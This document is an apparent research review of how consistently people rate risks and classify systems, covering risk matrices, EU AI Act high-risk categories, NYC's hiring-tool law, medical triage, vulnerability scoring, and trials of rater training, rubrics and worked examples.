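*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argues that different users can give opposite ratings to the same fully quantified risk. One reason is that severity has no single value when the consequences are uncertain. Suppose everyone accepts that a medical chatbot's error has a 95% chance of delaying treatment by a day and a 5% chance of killing the patient. An assessor who rates the typical outcome would call the severity minor, while one who rates the worst outcome would call it catastrophic. Because they already agree on the probabilities, they need an instruction about which outcome to rate rather than more testing of the chatbot.

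Matrices can also hide disagreement, because one category can contain very different risks. Vatanpour and colleagues used a matrix to rate 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood. Risks in the "low" category, calculated as frequency times severity, ranged from 0.003 to 3. Two assessors whose estimates differed by a factor of a thousand could therefore have chosen the same category.

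Assessors could also agree on the wrong order of risks. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, risk is their product, and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.1 has a risk of 0.06 but counts as "medium", because one of its values is high. A hazard with 0.4 for both has a risk of 0.16 but counts as "low". Cox shows that such errors are a particular danger when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. This pattern is plausible for AI systems, since developers have strong reasons to prevent the worst failures.

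### Do different professions see different risks?

The psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers disagreed partly because they had different clinical priorities. In another field, *German-language adaptation of the Bereavement Risk Assessment Tool (BRAT)* (2026) found little sign that mixing professions makes this problem worse, although mixing lawyers, engineers and ethicists might be expected to do so. The paper reports how consistently 55 assessors from five professions used a tool for rating bereavement risk. Alpha was 0.65 among doctors, 0.63 among nurses, 0.54 among both psychologists and social workers, and 0.49 among pastoral carers.

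For all 55 assessors together, alpha was 0.58, almost the same as the average for the separate professions. Mixing the professions should have lowered agreement if doctors and pastoral carers had held systematically different views of the same cases, so most of the disagreement was evidently between members of the same profession. AI risk could be different, because an engineer and a human rights lawyer may be thinking of different harms. But lawyers also disagree among themselves, as Hanif and colleagues' legal group did on the non-obvious cases.

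### What a provider gains from a low rating

A provider that classifies its system as not high-risk avoids the cost of complying with the high-risk duties and can start selling sooner. Its customers also avoid the duties that apply to organisations using high-risk systems, which makes the product easier to sell.

Suppose, as an invented example, that complying with the rules for a higher risk category costs a provider €200,000. If an authority finds that the provider deliberately mislabelled its system, the provider must still comply and also pay a €1 million fine. With a 3% chance of getting caught, the expected cost of mislabelling is 3% of €1.2 million, or €36,000. Mislabelling is cheaper than complying unless the chance of getting caught is above about 17%.

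Most providers can benefit without lying, because the evidence often supports more than one answer. Gasiola and colleagues note that a cautious assessor can use the upper end of the plausible range for a harm's probability, while an assessor who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation can use the lower end. If 300 test conversations produce no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At a million conversations a year, the system could produce anywhere from zero to about 10,000 harmful ones. Privacy violations and other intangible harms may leave no visible evidence, so later experience might not show that the lower estimate was wrong.

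Some incentives favour a high rating. Liebl and Klein expected companies to choose the high-risk category when in doubt, and some large customers may prefer a supplier that has done the extra work it requires. Legal departments also have a reason to be cautious, because they get little credit for the money an exemption saves and much of the blame if an authority rejects it.

Self-interest, unlike noise, pushes ratings in a consistent direction. If every provider of CV rankers chose the lower category, they would agree perfectly, and disagreement would appear only when someone without the same interest checked their classifications.

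Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools without a bias audit. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers initially decide whether their own software does that. An employer that decides it doesn't doesn't have to publish anything, so outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that uses no software or one that is breaking the law.

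In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews. The comptroller also wrote, in a notice reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the city had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish audits.

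The auditors and the city also judged the same employers very differently. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city had found one. If each possible breach was at a different company and the city's one was among the 17, the two agreed on 16 companies (50%), with a kappa of about 0.06 and positive agreement of 11%. The auditors may have been too strict, since they counted potential breaches and were looking for failures in the city's work. But the comparison suggests that official checks don't necessarily correct employers' judgements.

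The AI Act should make some low ratings easier to find, because a provider that claims an Article 6(3) exemption has to register the system. A provider that decides its product falls outside Annex III altogether doesn't need to register it, so an authority would have to find it some other way.

### Triage, vulnerability scoring and AI classification

The three tasks differ in most of the conditions that affect agreement:

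| | Emergency triage | Vulnerability scoring | AI Act classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor rates | How urgently a patient needs care | How severe a software flaw is | What a system is for and whether it could harm people |
| How observable the facts are | Mostly observable within minutes | Often testable, but many analysts see only a description | Functions are observable; effects on rights often aren't |
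| Feedback | Often within hours or days | Little, since a severity score predicts no particular event | None yet on binding classifications |
| Training | Usually a short standard course | Optional, and few analysts in the main study had taken FIRST's course | No standard course |
| How rare the top category is | Rare: 4 of 262 patients in the Malaysian ESI sample | High scores are common | Prohibited systems are rare; about a fifth to a quarter were high-risk in two German samples |
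| Who profits from a low rating | Hardly anyone, though a full department has a motive | The software's vendor | The provider, which usually assigns the rating |

Feedback may be the most important difference over time. A nurse who sends a patient to the waiting room can see the patient collapse an hour later. If a CV ranker wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant and the provider may never find out. But nurses' poor accuracy on standard cases shows that feedback isn't enough, and many nurses probably never learn what happened to a patient after triage.

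The table gives good reasons to expect less agreement on AI systems than on patients, but classifying AI systems also has some advantages. A provider can take weeks, question the engineers and test the product, while a triage nurse has a few minutes with a patient whose condition may be changing. The Act also settles much of the severity judgement in advance. Legislators have already put automated hiring on a list, for example, so an assessor only has to decide whether the tool ranks applicants, not how harmful that use is. Triage nurses have to judge for themselves whether a situation is high-risk, and they often get it wrong.

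This argument is convincing for products with one clear purpose. All five experts in Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues' study called the CV ranker high-risk, and trained assessors could plausibly agree on such products as often as nurses agree on patients. The argument is much weaker for the exemptions. Once a provider claims that its tool poses no significant risk, the assessor must again judge probability and severity, with less observable evidence than a nurse has.

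A list is much less helpful for classifying general-purpose systems. An AI assistant that writes emails can also rank job applicants, mark essays or help decide who gets a loan. One assessor might consider only the uses the provider advertises, while another considers the uses customers will predictably find, so they could put the same system in different risk categories.

A long list of uses also gives assessors more chances to disagree. Suppose an assistant has 30 possible uses, none of which is high-risk, and each assessor wrongly flags any one use 2% of the time. If one flagged use is enough to make the system high-risk, each assessor has a 45% chance of calling it high-risk. Two assessors working independently would agree on the category only about half the time. For a product with just one of those uses, they would agree 96% of the time.

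## Does training make assessors agree more?

Training probably helps assessors agree, but less than one might hope. Some randomised trials found no gain, and most of the encouraging results come from longer courses or from studies with weaker designs. Nearly all the evidence concerns job appraisal, medical exams and the labelling of speech and text. The legal experts in AIReg-Bench had a training session and the AIVSS assessors had two practice examples, but neither study had an untrained group for comparison.

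### How a calibration session works

Calibration training means rating the same cases as other people, comparing answers and discussing the differences. Suppose a company has six compliance officers who classify AI products under the AI Act. A session could run like this:

1. Each officer classifies the same 20 systems alone and writes down the reasons.
2. The organiser compares the answers with each other and with a reference, such as the Commission's published examples.
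3. The officers discuss the systems they disagreed on. They might discover that two of them call any tool "preparatory" if a human makes the final decision.
4. The organiser adds what they settled to the company's guide.
5. Each officer classifies 20 new systems alone, using the revised guide.

Step 5 needs new systems because officers might remember what the group decided about the old ones. Suppose two officers gave the same answer for 14 of the first 20 systems. If they classified those systems again after the discussion, they might match on all 20 from memory alone. If they match on 16 of 20 new systems, training has raised their agreement from 70% to 80%.

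The officers also have to answer before they discuss the new systems. Otherwise, a junior officer may repeat the head of legal's opinion, and the company would count one judgement twice.

Even the rise to 80% may not be due to training. The two extra matches could be luck, the second set of systems could be easier to classify, and officers may improve with practice alone. A proper test therefore needs a second group of officers who classify both sets without training in between.

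### Frame-of-reference training

Psychologists who study job appraisal have tested frame-of-reference training more than any other method. The trainer explains each quality that assessors will rate and describes the behaviour that belongs at each level. The assessors then rate a recorded example, and the trainer reveals the experts' score and the reasons for it. The aim is for assessors to share the same idea of what, say, a 4 for leadership looks like.

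Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed frame-of-reference training alongside three other methods: warning assessors about common rating errors, teaching them what each quality means, and teaching them to observe behaviour more carefully. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the review with over four times as many studies. They concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate, though some measures of accuracy improve more than others.

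One of the measures that improved most, Borman's differential accuracy, is a correlation between an assessor's ratings and the reference ratings. Like the "consistency" version of the ICC, it is unaffected by how strict an assessor is overall, so an improvement in it is weak evidence that training would help people choose the right risk category.

*Rater training*, an experiment in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, tested the parts of the method separately and used a more demanding comparison group than earlier studies had. Practice ratings made assessors more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the gain. The explanatory content made assessors agree more with each other but did not make them more accurate than the comparison group. A company with only an afternoon for training should probably spend most of it having assessors classify cases and hear the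 right answers, and less of it on a lecture about Article 6.

### Randomised trials with doctors

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic randomly assigned 31 doctors who supervise trainees to attend a workshop either immediately or after the trial. The workshop combined all four kinds of training. Four weeks later, the doctors rated videos of trainees with patients. Agreement (ICC) had risen from 0.40 to 0.43 in the trained group and from 0.43 to 0.53 in the group still waiting for its workshop. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the rise in the untrained group shows that researchers without a comparison group could mistake such a rise for an effect of training.

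The researchers also looked at how all 52 doctors who eventually attended the workshop rated real consultations. The ICC was 0.18 in the year before the workshop and 0.34 in the year after, but the typical error in a rating stayed about the same. The rise may therefore only reflect a more varied set of trainees, and is weak evidence that the doctors had become more consistent. Their average confidence did rise, from 3.8 to 4.4 on a six-point scale.

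Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, cited the Mayo trial among several disappointing results and suspected that earlier training had been too general and given too long before the exam. They recruited 171 doctors who examine students at 12 British medical schools. In a session of about 35 minutes, the trained group marked two recordings of the exact task they were about to examine, one excellent and one borderline. After each recording, they saw the score and reasons from a panel of 11 experienced examiners. They then discussed both recordings for ten minutes. Both groups gave two new performances a score out of 27.

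Training didn't bring the marks closer together. The typical distance from the group's average was 3.0 points with training and 2.5 without, a difference that could be chance. But it did change the examiners' verdicts on the borderline performance, which the panel had narrowly failed:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the borderline performance, like the panel | 18 of 84 (21%) | 32 of 87 (37%) |
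| Passed the good performance, like the panel | 79 of 84 (94%) | 77 of 87 (89%) |
| Pairs with the same verdict, borderline performance | 66% | 53% |
| Pairs with the same verdict, good performance | 89% | 79% |

The last two rows are calculated from the counts in the first two. On the borderline performance, training made examiners more accurate, by the panel's standard, but less likely to agree with each other. Most untrained examiners gave the wrong verdict, and training moved some of them to the right one, which split the group more evenly. If the share of trained examiners giving the right verdict had kept rising past 50%, agreement would have started to recover. A company that tracked only agreement might have dropped a training course that was starting to work.

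The panel's verdict is itself open to question, because its members' marks for that performance ranged from 10 to 21.

Yeates and colleagues also report that training brought outlying examiners closer to the average on the borderline performance, but their method may have exaggerated the effect. They identified outliers by the mark each examiner gave to the first video they watched. For the untrained group, this was one of the two test videos, so every untrained outlier had by definition given an extreme mark in the test. The trained group seems to have been sorted on a practice video instead, so its outliers had not necessarily given an extreme mark in the test.

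Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* describes another randomised trial, which gave some of 47 surgeons frame-of-reference training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect either.

Training can appear far more effective in before-and-after studies than in randomised trials. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, the ICC rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after assessors learned to use a new form for scoring trainee doctors' teaching. Some of that gain may well be real, because people have a lot to learn about a form they have never seen. The doctors in the randomised trials were already experienced at judging trainees and probably had habits that were harder to change.

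### Does longer training work better?

The largest comparison of trained and untrained assessors comes from linguistics. Bayerl and Paul, in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, combined 346 percent-agreement figures from 96 studies in which people labelled the meanings of words, the rhythm and intonation of speech, or individual speech sounds. Average agreement was 81% for trained assessors and 70% for untrained ones. Where studies described how much training there was, the averages were:

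| Training | Average agreement | Number of figures | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive, such as two days or more | 86% | 28 | 5 |
| Light, such as one day or less | 75% | 40 | 7 |
| None | 70% | 32 | 11 |

The Mayo workshop and the British session would probably count as light training under this definition, so their poor results fit the pattern fairly well.

The table compares different studies, however, not people assigned to different amounts of training. Of the 32 figures for untrained assessors, 19 come from labelling word meanings, where agreement is lower than for rhythm and intonation. Comparisons within one type of labelling are therefore safer. For rhythm and intonation, average agreement was 93% with intensive training and 83% with either light training or none. For speech sounds, it was 78% with intensive training, 67% with light training and 26% with none, but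 the last average comes from only three results.

Bayerl and Paul often had to judge how intensive the training was from a paper's wording, and researchers who got good agreement may have been more likely to call their assessors "well-trained". Agreement was also generally lower in studies with more categories or more assessors.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that training makes assessors agree more. Yeates and colleagues describe a programme by Kogan and colleagues that spread six hours of training over three months and moderately reduced the differences between assessors. They suggest that the total amount of training, or its repetition, may matter more than holding it just before the exam. But Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* and found no consistent link between the length of training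 and its effect. In one of those studies, examiners with two and a half hours of training agreed no better than those with half an hour or none.

### Courses for triage nurses and security analysts

Triage courses seem to improve nurses' answers in the short term. In *The first positive evidence that training improves triage decisions in Greece*, 36 emergency nurses got significantly more questions right after a 45-minute online course on the Swiss triage scale. They answered the same questionnaire before and after the course, so some of the improvement may have come from remembering the questions or looking up the answers in between. In *Effect of triage training on nurses with Emergency severity index*, a study without random assignment, Pontisidis, Bellali and colleagues (2024) also found that accuracy rose straight after a course.

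An Eritrean study, *Effect of triage training on the knowledge application and practice improvement*, followed nurses for three months. Before the course, 45% could define triage, compared with 90% immediately afterwards and 94% at the follow-up. But a nurse who can define triage may still put a patient in the wrong level. Most of these nurses had never had emergency training at work, so they had more to gain than staff who already use a triage scale every day.

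None of these results shows whether two nurses agree more after a course. More accurate nurses usually agree more, but the British examiners show that accuracy and agreement can move in opposite directions.

For vulnerability scoring, the evidence that training may not help is weak, because it comes from the few analysts in Wunder and colleagues' survey who had taken FIRST's course. They had chosen to take it, so they may already have differed from other analysts. A better test would assign analysts to the course at random and then have everyone score new flaws, including some whose scores depend on scope.

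### How long do the gains last?

The follow-up results in Thampy and colleagues' review show no consistent trend over time. Researchers found no benefit four days after one course or two months after another, but two studies reported gains after one month.

The better of those two studies involved 36 physiotherapists. Half took part in two 90-minute online discussions and were more accurate than the others straight afterwards and a month later, though those who were already accurate did not benefit. In the other study, nine assessors re-scored the same two videos, and the review contradicts itself about whether their agreement improved significantly.

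At two months, the examiners agreed no better, even though they also re-scored videos they had seen before, which should have helped them. Nobody tested them immediately after the course, so we can't tell whether its effect had faded or it had never worked.

Bayerl and Paul nevertheless advise checking agreement repeatedly and retraining assessors at regular intervals, because earlier research on language tests suggested that the effects of training don't last. This seems sensible, but Thampy and colleagues found no study of refresher courses for medical examiners, even though many institutions require them.

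Training in AI risk categories can also go out of date. Legislators narrowed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026, so an assessor who learned the term in 2025 learned a broader definition. Berlin and Swanda (2026) met the same problem at Cisco, where they write rules for classifying harmful chatbot conversations. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, they consider it too expensive to retrain people every time the rules change. A small provider's compliance officer would also get little practice between courses.

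### What higher agreement can hide

If two compliance officers' agreement rises from 70% to 90% after a course, they may have learned to apply the rule. They may also have picked up the trainer's habits or become reluctant to give extreme ratings. All of these raise agreement, but only learning to apply the rule reliably makes the categories more accurate.

If a company's trainer is a cautious lawyer who calls every human resources tool high-risk, the officers will learn to agree with each other, even about tools that the Commission exempts. If a competitor's trainer has the opposite habit, officers at each company will agree more with their colleagues and less with officers at the other company.

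Medical examiners often become stricter after training, according to Thampy and colleagues. In one of the studies they reviewed, 21 doctors marked videos of 242 students, and those who had taken a 90-minute course were stricter but no more accurate. Bayerl and Paul found that when people labelled rhythm and intonation, experts agreed with each other 87% of the time, as did novices, but agreement in mixed groups was only 78%, apparently because each group had its own shared habits.

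To detect this, an organiser can take the reference answers from someone other than the trainer, or compare officers who had different trainers.

Reluctance to give extreme ratings is easier to spot. Suppose the correct levels for five systems are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and two assessors rate all of them 3. They agree on all five systems but are right about only one. Thampy and colleagues report that six assessors often marked excellent performances as average after a three-day course in Tanzania. The study had no untrained group, so the course may not have been the cause. Under the AI Act, the equivalent would be an assessor who is reluctant to call a system prohibited and calls it high-risk instead.

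Training that concentrates on rating errors may teach people to avoid suspicious-looking patterns in their ratings without making them better at judging the case in front of them. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Error training reduced the halo effect, in which one general impression influences every rating, but it did not make the ratings more accurate. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient.

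### Missing facts and different values

Assessors can't learn from training whether a customer will use a battery analytics product in a power station, but they can all learn to ask the customer, or to leave the category open until they get an answer. Training can also teach them all to make the same assumption, for example that customers will put a product to its riskiest plausible use. That would raise agreement considerably, but the assessors would know no more about the product, and they would all be wrong whenever the assumption was wrong.

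Training does less to reduce disagreements that come from differences in values. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers still disagreed after practising together. For *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 medical examiners who had compared their marks with a panel's. Some adjusted their standards, while others dismissed the panel's score, especially if they found its reasons unconvincing, as Thampy and colleagues note.

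Edwards and colleagues point out that researchers can treat differences between experts as errors or as legitimate differences of opinion. For legal categories, treating them as errors is usually more practical. A court or regulator can decide what an exemption means, trainers can teach that meaning, and a lawyer who thinks the exemption is too generous can still apply it correctly. For severity ratings, there is often no such authority to settle disagreements. If a trainer persuades a panel to weigh privacy against safety the same way, the panel's ratings will look more reliable, but the people who use them will no longer see that experts disagree about the trade-off.

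## Do rubrics, decision trees and worked examples make assessors agree more?

Better written instructions can make assessors agree more, and the results are most encouraging for worked examples. At a Texas hospital, two sets of staff graded the same adult patients and agreed on 74% of them. After the hospital drew up a list of examples, the two sets agreed on 91% of a later group. The evidence for decision trees and numerical rules is weaker, because assessors still have to judge the facts they use in them.

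### 361 people and four frameworks

The largest experiment on AI systems is in *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Aiken recruited 361 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and they made 1,831 classifications. Each person read one of four frameworks and used it to classify a few systems from short descriptions. The systems included a missile defence system, a credit scorer and software that finds icebergs in satellite images.

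| Framework | Levels of autonomy | Levels of impact | Other scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High, medium, low, none | High, medium, low | None |
| B | Significant, some, minimal | High, medium, low | None |
| C | Action, decision, perception | High, medium, low | None |
| D | High, medium, low, none | Fundamental values, well-being, no impact | Seven, such as sector and type of data |

In framework C, a system has "action" autonomy if it acts without a human, "decision" autonomy if it makes a prediction or recommendation that a human acts on, and "perception" autonomy if it only flags information for a human to evaluate.

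Aiken counted a rating as consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level. The threshold is above 50% to allow for sampling error, so that a "consistent" rating probably reflects a true majority. The standard is still lenient, because if 65% of people choose one level and the rest split evenly between two others, two people picked at random will agree only 48% of the time.

Even so, fewer than half of the ratings under framework C were consistent enough to pass. People were consistent about the impact of five of the eight systems and the autonomy of two. Under framework D, slightly more ratings passed across all nine of its scales (51%), but on autonomy and impact alone the share was about the same as under C.

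The best-designed part of the experiment tested a rubric, a short table that summarises the levels. Everyone in the first round used framework A, but only about half of them could consult the rubric while classifying. Those with the rubric gave more consistent ratings and matched the experts' answers significantly more often than those without it, who matched them on 43% of ratings. The significance test seems to treat the 1,820 ratings as independent, although they came from 182 people who gave ten each, so the result is less certain than it looks. People with the rubric still disagreed often. Pairs of them agreed only 28% of the time about the autonomy of two of the systems, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random among four levels.

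Aiken also credits framework C's descriptive labels. A person who reads "action" knows to ask whether the system acts by itself, while "high" gives no such hint. The results support this only weakly. Framework C had fewer levels and shorter definitions than A, and different people tested it three months later. (The number of levels may matter little, since triage studies found no clear advantage for three over five.)

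Framework B is a fairer comparison for C because it also had three levels and short definitions. C's lead over B came mainly from impact, which both frameworks rated "high", "medium" or "low", so the new autonomy labels can't easily explain that lead. With only eight systems, a change in the result for one system moves a scale's overall result by 12.5 percentage points. CSET's later summary, *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, reports only "some evidence" for the labels.

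The difference between impact and autonomy is clearer. Using framework C, people matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings and 48% of autonomy ratings. Under frameworks B and C, pairs of people agreed 94% of the time about the impact of the missile defence system. A faulty missile defence system could obviously kill people, but judging its autonomy requires some idea of how it works.

People were worse at rating impact when the stakes were less obvious. For example, one system scores the quality of face images for developers of facial recognition. The experts saw little risk in it, but 64% of people using framework D said it posed a risk to fundamental rights. That share was just below Aiken's threshold for a consistent rating. Aiken suspects news about facial recognition influenced their answers.

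These respondents were members of the public who spent an average of just under 11 minutes on the whole survey, and only 13% reported high familiarity with AI. Expertise may not have helped much, though, since eleven US officials who took the survey matched the experts on 58% of ratings, compared with 52% for the public.

The systems are also from 2020, and each did one job. A current AI assistant can draft an email for approval or send it unprompted, depending on the customer's settings, so one careful assessor could reasonably put it in "decision" and another in "action".

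### One disagreement in a decision tree

Decision trees break a judgement into a series of small questions. SSVC, a system for deciding how urgently to fix a software flaw, is one of the few trees whose developers tested whether assessors agreed. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) presented it in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* as a hypothesis for others to test and improve.

In the pilot described in CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, six analysts rated nine flaws twice, once as the supplier of the faulty product and once as an organisation that uses it. They all had the same fact sheet for each flaw and answered alone. They then met to discuss their differences and could change their answers before the researchers calculated agreement.

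| What the analysts rated | Possible answers | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether attackers are exploiting the flaw | 3 | 0.81 |
| Whether an attack gives partial or total control | 2 | 0.68 |
| How exposed the affected system is | 3 | 0.48 |
| How valuable the product is to its supplier | 2 | 0.26 |
| Effect on the organisation's mission | 5 | 0.15 |
| Effect on safety | 5 | 0.12 |
| **Final priority for users** | 4 | 0.30 |
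| **Final priority for suppliers** | 4 | 0.23 |

The analysts agreed well about exploitation, which they could mostly read off the fact sheet, but hardly better than chance about the harm to safety or to the mission. The low kappas understate their agreement a little, because Fleiss's kappa counts near misses as full disagreements, and on the safety question no two analysts were more than two steps apart on the five-step scale. The kappas for the final priorities may also be too low. The researchers seem to have compared whole paths through the tree, which would count two analysts as disagreeing if they reached the same priority by different routes.

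A single disagreement can still change the outcome, because each answer decides which question comes next. Take the software that suggests routes to truck drivers, one of appliedAI's doubtful cases, and suppose that it also builds a profile of each driver. A simplified tree for the AI Act could begin like this:

1. Does the system allocate tasks to workers? If not, it isn't high-risk.
2. Does it profile them? If so, it is high-risk.
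3. Does it only do preparatory work? If so, it is exempt.

One assessor thinks the software only makes recommendations, so answers "no" to the first question and stops. Another answers "yes", moves on to the question about profiling and calls the software high-risk. The first assessor would have given the same answer about profiling but never reached that question.

With a checklist, a single disagreement is less likely to change the category. If a system is high-risk when at least three of five answers are "yes", a disagreement about one answer changes the category only when the other four are split two and two. But the Act doesn't classify systems by points, so a checklist that just counted "yes" answers would often give the wrong legal answer.

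Five of the six analysts had written SSVC, so they probably agreed more than outsiders would. The sixth exposed two assumptions that the other five shared but hadn't explained. CERT/CC made about ten changes after the pilot. For example, it dropped the question about the product's value to its supplier because it saw no clear way to improve agreement, and it moved the exploitation question to the start because the answer is easier to verify. The researchers didn't repeat the test with the revised version, so the pilot doesn't show whether the changes worked.

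Decision trees probably help most when each question is easy to answer consistently, which would also fit Hanif and colleagues' mixed results with a similar aid. Including a question like "Does it pose a significant risk?" in a tree doesn't make it easier to answer.

### Worked examples for anaesthetists

Before an operation, anaesthetists use the American Society of Anesthesiologists' physical status scale to grade how ill the patient is. Class I means healthy, class II mild disease and class III severe disease, with further classes for sicker patients. Clinicians had long disagreed about where "mild" ends, and in 2014 the society added examples. The examples put smokers and people with a body mass index (BMI) between 30 and 40 in class II, and people with a BMI of 40 or more in class III.

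Hurwitz and colleagues (2017), in *Adding Examples to the ASA-Physical Status Classification Improves Correct Assignment to Patients*, asked clinicians to grade ten invented patients twice, first using only the definitions and then with examples added. Correct answers rose from 5.8 to 7.7 among clinicians trained in anaesthesia and from 5.4 to 8.0 among those without such training, so the specialists lost their small lead.

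The study measured accuracy, not agreement, which may have risen by less. If two clinicians are each right 58% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on the right answer in about 34% of cases. At 77% accuracy, the figure is 59%. But clinicians can also agree on a wrong answer, so agreement could have been well above 34% before they saw the examples. Everyone also graded the same patients a second time, and some would probably have improved just by thinking again.

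A later project at the same institution measured agreement on real patients. *Improving agreement of ASA physical status class* (Abouleish, Vinta and colleagues, 2020) compared the grade each patient received at a clinic before surgery with the grade the anaesthetist gave on the day of surgery. Where the two differed, the researchers read the patient's records to find which condition caused the difference. High BMI and high blood pressure were the most common causes in adults.

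The society's examples covered only nine of the 19 adult conditions that repeatedly caused disagreement, so the researchers wrote their own for most of the others. For instance, they put a patient who needs oxygen at home in class III. They then taught the full list to staff and posted it at the clinic's workstations.

| | Before (2013) | After (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, adults | 74% | 91% |
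| Weighted kappa, adults | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Same class, children | 63% | 84% |
| Weighted kappa, children | 0.48 | 0.78 |

Practice on particular cases is unlikely to explain this large improvement, since the patients were different. However, the project had no comparison group, and the two measurements were three years apart. Staff may have changed, and the teaching may have contributed as much as the list.

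Agreement was already close to its limit of around 97%. In about a tenth of the original disagreements about adult patients, the anaesthetist on the day had information that the clinic lacked, so even perfect examples could not have prevented them.

The researchers wrote no examples for advanced age or for patients with several mild illnesses, because the hospital's anaesthetists couldn't agree on the right class. Examples can pass on an answer only after someone has settled it. They can also reflect only one hospital's conventions. Another hospital could have put home oxygen in a different class and reached the same 91% among its own staff.

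### Numbers in place of judgement

BMI caused disagreement even though anyone can calculate it. Dyer, Kor and colleagues (2024), in *Improvement in Accuracy and Concordance of American Society of Anesthesiologist's Physical Status*, also mention earlier findings that grades vary for this objective measure. When staff at the Texas hospital had only the definitions, they had no cut-offs to show which class a given BMI belonged in. Car safety engineers have had the opposite problem, with cut-offs but no agreed number to compare with them.

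Under the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (whether people can avoid the harm). A table converts the three ratings into one of five safety levels, from QM (no special requirements) through A, B and C to D. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2017), Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues tested whether numerical rules would make experts agree more.

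Twelve experts in three groups rated two hazards for a self-driving pod with no steering wheel and a top speed of 25 km/h. They rated the same hazards in each of four 25-minute rounds. The researchers handed out rules for rating severity and controllability before the third round, and moved people between groups after the first and third rounds.

| Round | Rules | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unexpectedly |
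|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Three different levels | A, A, A |

Comparing rounds 2 and 3 is the cleanest test of the rules because the groups were the same, and agreement fell. The complete agreement on braking in round 4 is weaker evidence because by then people had discussed the hazard three times and changed groups twice. One group also rated the severity a step higher than the other two, but all three sets of ratings happened to give an A in the table.

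The severity rules depend on the pod's speed, but nobody told the groups how fast it was going, so each had to assume a speed. If the pod hits a pedestrian who is walking at 5 km/h, the severity is S1 when the pod is moving below 11 km/h and S3 when it is moving above 16 km/h. With the most frequent exposure and medium controllability, S1 gives a safety level of A and S3 gives a C. Two groups could therefore follow the rules correctly and end up two levels apart. All three groups did make different assumptions about the system and the hazard.

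Khastgir and colleagues had also removed details from the rules to fit the workshop, such as the type of collision, and the experts filled these gaps differently. Ratings of controllability varied more with the rules than without them. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the same rating, but the groups' exposure ratings also differed.

This experiment suggests that a numerical rule needs instructions for finding the number, although with only 12 people and two hazards it can't show that numerical rules fail in general. The equivalent for an AI system might be a limit on the number of people it affects, which would work only if assessors knew whether to count current users, expected users or everyone who appears in the data.

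### Where practitioners get stuck on the AI Act

*Self-Service or Not?*, by researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested a web tool that uses a decision tree to lead users through the AI Act's categories. The 78 participants worked for a large, unnamed company, and nearly all had a real AI system of their own to classify. Eleven used the tool while the researchers watched, and 67 used it alone.

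The tool offered definitions, examples, links to the law and an expert's contact details. People who worked alone opened the definitions and examples most often. Only six of the 67 (9%) looked up the expert, yet having an expert available scored highest of all the kinds of help in the questionnaire. Perhaps only a few people needed an expert, but they needed one badly. Only half of the observed participants who gave feedback felt confident about classifying a system with the tool alone.

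Three problems came up repeatedly:

- **Safety components.** The Act's definition differs from the one in machinery law, so an engineer who knows the older definition can apply it without noticing the mistake.
- **Other EU product laws.** Users had to know whether any of 20 laws required an outside assessment of their product. Of the 21 people who reported difficulties when working alone, nine named this question.
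- **Intended use and misuse.** When users reached the list of banned practices, several thought about how someone could abuse their system instead of what it was for, and often chose the wrong category.

Better instructions, such as adding "as intended by the provider" to the question, could largely fix the third problem. Fixing the second requires facts about product law that a tool can only partly supply. Systems with many functions or undecided features were also hard to classify, as the CSET results would suggest.

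The study did not measure agreement, because each person classified a different system. Its evidence that definitions and examples help comes from what people opened and how they felt. Having a second colleague classify each system with the same tool would have roughly doubled the work but produced the first large measurement of agreement under the final Act.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

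The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. They follow the structure of Article 6 and are meant to give examples for every area and use. The Commission warns that the lists aren't exhaustive and that it may update them.

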